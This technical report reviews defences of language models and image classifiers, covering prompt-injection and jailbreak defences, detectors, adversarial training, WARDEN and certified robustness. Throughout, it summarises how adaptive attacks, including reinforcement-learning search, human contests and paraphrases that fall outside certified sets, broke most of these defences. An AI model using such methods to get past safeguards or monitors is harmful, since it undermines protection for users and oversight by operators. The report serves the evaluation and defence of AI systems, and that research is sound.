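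Zou and colleagues reported that the circuit breakers defence cut the average success rate of nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests on Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8%. The next month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate from changing the numbers that represent words inside the model. Chatbot users can't do this, and Schwinn noted that the result might not carry over to realistic attacks. Nasr's team later used reinforcement learning to reach 100% with ordinary text.

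StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are defences against prompt injection. The software around the model puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separately labelled parts of the input, and the model is trained to follow instructions only from the trusted part. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built Meta-SecAlign on an earlier defence called SecAlign. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injected instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

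Chen's team put some of the injected instructions at the start of the data and some at the end. When all of them came at the end, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's own request, and completed only 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. When the positions varied, it completed 84.5%.

*StruQ* (2024) reported security against a wide range of human-written injections, including adaptive ones. Nasr's reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, and the automated search raised it to 96%. The rate was 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Chen's team had retrained to make Meta-SecAlign, without any defence.

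Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones, as researchers had already found with image classifiers. This plausibly explains the results for StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, but it fits Circuit Breakers less well. Zou's team trained on harmful answers rather than known attacks so that the defence would not depend on how an attacker elicited those answers.

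### Detectors and hidden checks

A stand-alone detector is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. Nasr's team tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks, while Model Armor's design is not public. The attacker could see the detector's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the automated search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and at least 90% against each of the other three.

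Data Sentinel is one of two other defences that depend on a check the attacker is not supposed to know about. It gives a separate model the untrusted text and a secret word to repeat. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from its task, and the system rejects the text. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained this detector by alternately strengthening the injections and the detector itself, and reported that it caught adaptive attacks. Nasr's reinforcement-learning attack evaded it every time. The main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

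*MELON* (2025) describes a defence that runs an assistant twice on the same data, replacing the user's task with a neutral one in the second run. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the data, because the second run didn't include the user's request. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks that get past this defence succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about the defence and in 95% when the attacker knew its design.

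Nasr's team tested seven of the defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same AgentDojo cases, so the results for those seven can be compared. The MELON figure appears to be for an attacker who knew that defence's design.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
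| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard did best against the search, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defence. Some of PIGuard's apparent robustness may therefore come from blocking harmless data, and the researchers say it is unclear how much would remain at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

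A static test can also make a model with no added defence look safe. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed in every case, while the search succeeded in 75%.

### People against programs

Nasr's team could compare the contest participants with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

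The comparison shows that a defence can survive an automated attack and still fail against a large group of people with an incentive to break it. A typical person isn't necessarily a better attacker than the automated search, though. Up to 500 people worked on each challenge, while the search had a single run, and the researchers think several runs would have helped it considerably. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

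### An earlier test on small models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection a few months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and retraining, on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks on assistants with tools. The assistants used two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker had full access to the models and the defences. Two defences did not suit the Llama assistant, so they were tested only on Vicuna. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the cases.

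The original injections succeeded against the undefended Llama assistant in only 9% of cases. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often, so an ordinary test of the undefended model would have understated how vulnerable the assistant was.

They also compared adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, with attacks of the same general kind that ignored it. One defence rewords incoming text to break up artificial strings of characters. On Llama, attacks that ignored this defence succeeded in 8% of cases, while adaptive attacks succeeded in 54%. A trained detector caught 61% of the original injections but at most 10% of the adaptive ones.

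The models were small even for 2025, and few real attackers have full access to both a model and its defences. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well several would work together.

### What the results do and do not show

A defence that can be broken may still be worth having if it makes attacks too expensive for most people. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources, but the search didn't need many attempts. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. An attacker who can open an account with the same assistant could practise that many times before planting an injection for someone else.

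Some defences did make attacks harder. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON nearly doubled it on GPT-5 Mini, from 58 to 110. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Both experts and beginners made submissions, so these shares are only rough evidence of how difficult an attack is. None of the figures measures how much money or how many hours of skilled work an attack would take.

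The twelve defences can't all be ranked either. The team tested the jailbreak defences on harmful requests, StruQ on whether an attacker could make a model write a chosen phrase, and Data Sentinel on how accurately the main model did the attacker's task. So an attack success rate of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 96% against Meta-SecAlign doesn't mean that Meta-SecAlign is slightly better.

The defences failed almost completely on other models, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Even these rates are far too high for an assistant that handles private email. The researchers believe a larger search budget would raise them, but they didn't test this.

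Defences that fail against determined attackers can still stop casual ones. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks, and recommend using them as a limited part of a larger system. The detector PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded in 30% of cases without it.

The twelve defences also don't cover every approach. The team left out assistants that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted data, because its attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen cases. The team notes, though, that such designs suit only some tasks. It also didn't test Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening a model's inputs and outputs.

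### Replies from the designers

Designers have mostly accepted the results of these retests. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen image defences. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ and was later one of the researchers who broke it.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues write that Meta-SecAlign "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection is not solved. Their own gradient-based attack succeeded in 47.1% of cases against the larger of their two main models, compared with 98.1% before retraining. The defence therefore about halved that attack's success rate, but it gave almost no benefit against Nasr's search. This suggests that the choice of adaptive attack can matter as much as whether one is used. Chen's team also reports that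 a newer attack, which hides instructions in images, succeeded against a version of Meta-SecAlign built on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026.

The researchers point to newer training methods meant to withstand adaptive attacks, including SecPO and SecOPD, which some of them helped to develop. But Data Sentinel and nearly all the thirteen image defences had also undergone adaptive tests by their designers, so a designer's own good result is weak evidence until other researchers have tried to break the defence.

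## Training models on attacks

Both defences that Athalye's team could not break used adversarial training. The stronger one came from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Researchers have tested the method most thoroughly on image classifiers, and some have since adapted it to language models.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the worst loss within a set *S* of allowed changes small:

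$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The expression to the right of "min" is the adversarial loss from the start of this report, which training now minimizes. For small colour photographs, *S* usually contains every change δ that alters each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

Training alternates between an inner and an outer loop:

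1. The program takes a batch of training images and adds random noise within the limit.
2. In the inner loop, it calculates which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, moves all of them a small step, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Mądry's team repeated this seven times per batch for colour photographs.
3. In the outer loop, it updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the altered images with their correct labels.
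4. It takes the next batch and attacks the updated model from scratch.

By Danskin's theorem, the update in step 3 reduces the worst-case loss if the inner loop finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The inner loop could also miss the worst change. To test this, Mądry's team started the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. The team conjectured that a model trained this way would resist any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that there could still be a few much worse changes that gradient-based searches don't find.

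### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

A list of adversarial examples is made for one set of weights. Training on the list lowers the loss at those points but does not limit it elsewhere in *S*. Once the weights have changed, the worst perturbation of an image is probably different, so the inner loop has to run again after every update.

Fresh attacks can also be too narrow. When Mądry's team replaced the inner loop with a single large step, the attack produced such a restricted set of altered images that the network learned to handle only those and had no resistance to the multi-step search. The team also reports that training on examples made for other, similar networks doesn't protect a model from an attacker who has its weights. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, whose designers prepared the injected instructions in advance, failed against Nasr's attacks in much the same way.

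Robustness also requires a larger network. A robust classifier has to separate the classes for every altered version of each image, not just the image itself, so it needs a more complicated boundary between them. The smallest networks that Mądry's team trained against the multi-step search assigned every image to the same class.

### The record on small photographs

The longest record comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests how accurately defended models classify these photographs under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Some use the model's weights, and the rest use only its outputs. If another attack has reduced a model's accuracy further, RobustBench ranks the model by that lower figure.

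AutoAttack searches for new changes to each image for each model, but it uses the same procedure against every defence. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks. These have sometimes lowered a model's measured accuracy considerably. The defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer, one of the thirteen that Tramèr's team broke, has an accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% under a stronger attack. The table gives each model's accuracy under the strongest attack recorded on the leaderboard as of April 2026.

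| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best from 2019, with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best from 2023, with 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best from 2024 and current leader, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

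Unlike most of the defences in the previous section, Mądry's has kept nearly all of its measured robustness. The model's accuracy was 45.8% under the team's own strongest attack in 2017, and the leaderboard's copy has an accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack.

The best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack. No entry on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, which could mean nobody has found a better method or researchers have moved on to other problems. MeanSparse, a 2024 model, appears to beat the leader with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.1%.

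### How far scale could take it

The leading model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, it would be

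$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The constants *A*, *B*, α and β describe how fast the loss falls as each grows, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computing power, was about one percentage point more accurate under attack. The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would require about 10^30 operations, or by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their largest training run used a little over 10^21 operations, so the prediction extrapolates to about a billion times more computation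 than they tested and is very uncertain.

They then asked whether people could do better than 90%. AutoAttack fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team classified these altered images, getting about 64% right on average. If people also got right every image that the model did, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, for example because the attack had removed any recognisable object or turned it into a convincing picture of a different one.

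The human score is a rough estimate from three people who knew the project. The comparison also favors people, because the attack was designed to find images that fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might lower their score further. But even with the invalid images excluded, the model scores 79.5% and people an estimated 96.5%, so most of the model's errors are genuine.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer an explanation for the remaining errors. Starting from random noise, they generated many images that a network confidently assigned to one class, and estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an undefended network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 directions, while photographs of real cats varied in about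 10 to 20, depending on the measure. If a network's "cats" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, a photograph of a dog will always be close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

Among 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, as this explanation predicts. Even the most robust networks accepted a far wider range of images than people do. The correlation doesn't prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust, because adversarial training could cause both.

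### The price in computing power and ordinary accuracy

Most adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses ten steps in the inner loop, so each training step takes about nine times as much compute as usual, according to Bartoldson's team. The large synthetic datasets increase the compute further.

Some versions of adversarial training need less compute, but they can fail suddenly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one of these, free adversarial training, with ten-step training on a fairly small network. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, free training scored 40% under AutoAttack and ten-step training scored 47%. At 16/255, free training fell to 0% and ten-step training to 22%.

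Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary images. The network that Mądry's team used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the same comparison for nearly all of 186 robust models from RobustBench. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap was 8.5 points, although the attacker there could change each pixel by only half as much. For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel had to use an undefended network of a related design instead. Excluding those approximate matches reduces the gap on CIFAR-100 to 14 points.

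The current leader's ordinary accuracy is only one point below that of the undefended model on the leaderboard, but this gap probably understates the trade-off. The leader is a much larger network and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images, which an undefended model could use too. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

Developers can adjust this trade-off. TRADES, the version of adversarial training that Bartoldson's team used, adds the loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for how much an attack changes the model's output. A larger weight on the penalty makes the model more robust but usually less accurate on unaltered images. Other researchers combine a robust network with an ordinary one. One such combination on the leaderboard is 95.2% accurate on unaltered images and 69.7% accurate under attack, but it has to run both networks on every image.

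### Changes the model did not train on

The objective covers only the changes in *S*. When Mądry's team allowed larger changes than in training, the model's accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply just beyond the training limit. But the model kept much of its resistance when the team limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, so some robustness can carry over to changes outside *S*.

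The robustness a model gains from training on attacks doesn't carry over to every kind of attack. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 study that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type and strength, the models did worse than random guessing, which is possible because an attacker steers the model towards wrong answers. The worst-case result also depends on the size of the largest changes tested, and the models did better on average across attacks.

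Talluri notes that later researchers have trained models on one type of attack after another without the models losing their resistance to earlier types. This helps against attacks that someone has thought of, but it does not guarantee resistance to new types.

### Adversarial training for language models

For a language model, the inner loop would have to search for the wording most likely to produce a harmful answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens, and the gradient is a poor guide to which to try. The gradient-based attack in Ehghaghi's study would take 170 to 500 hours on one graphics processor to attack 10,000 training requests once, and the results would start to go out of date with the first update to the weights.

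Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over words. Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so the inner loop can follow the gradient again. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, describe a version called CAT, which Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let *x* be the embeddings of a harmful request, *ŷ* a harmful answer and *y* a safe one. The inner loop finds a small change δ that makes *ŷ* more likely, and the outer loop minimises

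$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

where *f*_θ is the probability the model gives to an answer. The first average makes the safe answer more likely than the harmful one even under attack. The second covers ordinary questions *x_u* with good answers *y_u*, and without it the model could learn to refuse everything. A related method, CAPO, needs no ordinary questions because it penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

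Latent adversarial training makes the changes deeper inside the model, to its internal activity. Developers can use it without knowing which prompts would cause the harmful behaviour. Circuit Breakers also works on internal activity but has no inner loop that searches for attacks.

These methods need much less compute, but they train on attacks that a chatbot user could not carry out. An altered embedding usually matches no real word, and a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request may lie far outside the small changes used in training. Researchers therefore have to test whether the robustness carries over to text. MixAT, a later method, adds some attacks made of actual text to the inner loop. Zhang and colleagues also report evidence that training on short adversarial strings protects a model against much longer ones, which would reduce the compute needed to search over text.

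### WARDEN

Zhang's team developed WARDEN, published in May 2026, as an addition to CAT, CAPO and MixAT. All three give every attacked example in a batch the same importance, so a few very successful attacks can get lost in the average. WARDEN replaces the average of the losses *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ with

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

This gives example *i* a weight proportional to *e* to the power *L*ᵢ/τ. With τ = 1, an example whose loss is 3 counts about seven times as much as one whose loss is 1. With τ = 10, it counts only about 1.2 times as much. WARDEN adjusts τ during training, either by learning it along with the model's weights or by recalculating it at every step.

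The team tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. They used 40 HarmBench requests in four forms: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, and two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. The attack success rates below are averages over the four forms. The last two columns show scores on 40 simple, harmless questions.

| Model and method | No defence | Method alone | With WARDEN | Harmless questions, method alone | Harmless questions, with WARDEN |
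|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 85.6% | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 85.0% | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 11.3% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 5.0% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 85.6% | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 100% |

WARDEN lowered the attack success rate in every row, and on Mistral it more than halved it with little loss of usefulness. On Zephyr with CAPO, the score on harmless questions also fell by half, but scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only two or three points. The paper's abstract calls the loss of usefulness comparable to that of the older methods, which isn't true in this case. On Llama 3 with CAT, when WARDEN learned τ instead of recalculating it, no attack succeeded, but the score on harmless questions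 dropped from 100% to 65%.

The choice of training attacks seems to have mattered more than the weighting. On Zephyr, MixAT alone did far better than CAPO with WARDEN, and it hardly affected answers to harmless questions. On Llama 3, which already resisted most of these attacks, CAT alone brought no improvement.

The attacks were only weakly adaptive. AutoDAN and GCG search for prompts that work, but the team reports no attack designed to get around WARDEN or the methods it builds on. Unlike Nasr's team, it also didn't try reinforcement learning or human attackers. The test used only 40 requests, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 7%. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that giving more weight to the hardest known attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones.

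## Guarantees that can be proved

Adversarial training has held up well on small photographs, but a good score shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a defined set alters the model's decision, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

One way to get such a guarantee is to analyse whether any allowed change to the input could alter the network's answer, given its internal structure. As of 2019, exact methods of this kind had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units, too few to classify full-sized photographs. Randomised smoothing avoids this analysis because it needs only the network's answers.

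### Randomised smoothing

A smoothed classifier adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the network on every copy, and returns the most common class. It draws the noise for each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network picks the winning one with probability *p* on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

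$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 in 99% of cases. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius *R* is therefore about 1.16.

The proof works because the noisy copies of an altered image overlap with those of the original, so the votes can't change much. The worst possible network divides all images along a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. After an alteration of size *r*, even this network picks the original class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). In the example, an alteration of size 1 lowers the probability from 99% to about 63%. An alteration of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%, and a larger one could change the majority vote. The proof assumes nothing about the network,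 and no larger radius can be proved from *p* alone.

These radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 1 could change one value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. Brightening a whole photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 1/255 is an alteration of size 1.52, so a certificate with a radius of 1.16 doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give the same answer, although it almost certainly would.

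More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues tuned for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a guarantee out to that radius. The one tuned for a radius of 3 classified 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a guarantee out to radius 3.

### What it costs to estimate *p*

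Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from the votes. The observed share could be too high by chance, and a radius calculated from it would not be a guarantee. Cohen's team therefore used a lower confidence bound, a value that the true *p* exceeds with 99.9% confidence. This is what the bound does to the radius when σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% of votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
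|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.91 |

The last column is a ceiling. Even a perfectly robust classifier can't get a larger certificate from that many copies.

To calculate a radius, Cohen's team used 100,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds per photograph on one graphics processor. Classifying a photograph without calculating a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker could make this happen more often with alterations just inside the radius, where the right class still leads but only narrowly.

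### Denoisers in front of the classifier

Classifiers trained only on clean images do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen's team added noise to the training images. Salman and colleagues' *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form a single network.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from pictures. The team combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier and trained neither further. Such a model generates an image in hundreds of steps, but here denoising in a single step took less computation and was more accurate. The researchers suspect that further steps add invented detail that can mislead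 the classifier.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the share of photographs classified correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method compared | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The pretrained denoiser brought a large gain at small radii. At a radius of 3, which requires more noise, it did only slightly better than Cohen's network and worse than the best networks trained specifically for smoothing.

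*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports further gains on CIFAR-10 from also fine-tuning the classifier. With the same small classifier and σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 30.9% to 38.3%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 75.0% to 68.8%. A larger classifier reached a certified accuracy of 40.3% at a radius of 1 and 25.9% at 1.5.

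These guarantees are still much weaker than the robustness that adversarially trained models show in tests. On the RobustBench leaderboard, attacks can change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, and changing every value by that much produces a change of size 1.74. Even at the smaller radius of 1.5, the larger classifier has a guarantee for only about a quarter of images, while the leaderboard's best model classifies 73.7% correctly under attack.

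### Erase-and-check

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so certificates for language models rely on deleting words or randomly replacing them. These certificates usually cover a simple decision, such as whether a filter labels a request harmful, rather than the model's whole answer.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defense against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. It removes, in turn, each set of up to *d* tokens that the attacker could have added, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful. When the attacker has added at most *d* tokens, one of the versions checked is the original request, so the system catches the attack if the filter flags that request on its own.

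The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text:

- **At the end.** The system erases one token after another from the end, so *d* = 20 takes 21 checks.
- **In one block anywhere.** It erases every block of up to *d* tokens, which takes roughly *d* times as many checks as the prompt has tokens.
- **Scattered through the prompt.** It erases every combination of up to *d* tokens. A prompt of 50 tokens has 20,875 such combinations for *d* = 3 and more than 18 million for *d* = 6.

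The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on undisguised harmful requests. A filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such requests from AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, detected all 120 AdvBench requests held back from its training. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.5% on similar requests, and the rate on other kinds of harmful request could be much lower.

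Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen program may look alarming once its last words are erased. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts. In tests with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system passed about 97% of harmless prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT. The certificate doesn't cover these rates.

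### Certificates for replaced tokens

Erase-and-check assumes the attacker leaves the original request intact, but smoothing can also cover attacks that replace some of its words. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) randomly replaced tokens in many copies of a prompt and averaged a safety detector's verdicts on them. As in Cohen's proof, they then calculated the worst result that any detector with the same average could give after an attack.

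On AdvBench, a detector based on GPT-4o was provably robust to the replacement of any 2.02 tokens on average. When the attacker could replace tokens only in a padded region set aside for an adversarial suffix (a string added to the end of a request), a detector based on Llama 3 8B was provably robust to the replacement of 6.41 tokens on average.

Chen and colleagues also show why randomised defences need a proof. Their strongest attack, which had full access to the model and the defence, cut the refusal rate to 0–2% with four defences that don't use randomness, but models with three randomised defences still refused 62–88% of the time. The team doubts that this robustness is real, because the 20 tokens the attacker could add are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a detector. The randomness probably keeps the search from finding the right tokens, much as hidden gradients once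 did with image classifiers.

A larger claim from February 2026 doesn't hold up. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide all but a random *k* of the *N* tokens in the user's message, repeat this many times and take a majority vote. The certificate is meant to cover replaced tokens in the user's message but not in the developer's instructions. If an attacker has replaced *r* tokens, the chance that a run includes none of them is

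$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Cheng and colleagues' proof requires the winning answer to lead by more than 2(1 − ρ), but their theorem and algorithm require only 1 − 2ρ. When the system keeps 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token, so the lead would have to exceed 140 percentage points, which is impossible. Their reported average guarantee of about 14 to 15 tokens at this setting therefore doesn't follow from their proof. Keeping 30% could certify robustness to one replaced token if more than 80% of the votes agreed, but in their tests the model scored 56.1% on a general knowledge benchmark at that setting, compared with 67.9% when the system kept 70%.

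### Certificates that assume the attack is fragile

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. The certificate for SmoothLLM in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working whenever at least *k* of its characters change. This assumption is about the attack, and the defence does not ensure that it holds.

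In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely held. In one experiment, the attack success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, but the fitted curve levelled off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. Their replacement assumption allows a small share ε of attacks to survive the changes. But users have to estimate ε from attacks they already have, and the certificate holds only if the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, so it mainly estimates protection against familiar attacks and doesn't guarantee it against new ones.

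Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each disrupted copy, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model sees it. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one such copy. Their theorem states that a majority of *N* copies will lead to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

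$$\alpha \ge \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\log\tfrac1\epsilon}$$

With 100 copies, α has to be at least 65% for the system to refuse 99% of the time. But the theorem doesn't define a set of prompts for which α is that high. If an attack reduces α to 40%, voting over 100 copies lowers the chance of a refusal to about 3%. The word "guaranteed" in the title therefore applies to the vote count, not to any defined set of changes to the prompt.

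### Attacks outside the certified set

An attacker can use inputs outside the set that a certificate covers. A paraphrase can change nearly every word of a request, far more than two tokens. It also defeats the guarantee of erase-and-check, because erasing tokens can't recover the original wording. The filter may still recognise the paraphrase as harmful, but then the protection comes from the filter's general ability, which the proof assumes. The same is true of a request hidden in a long story or split over several messages.

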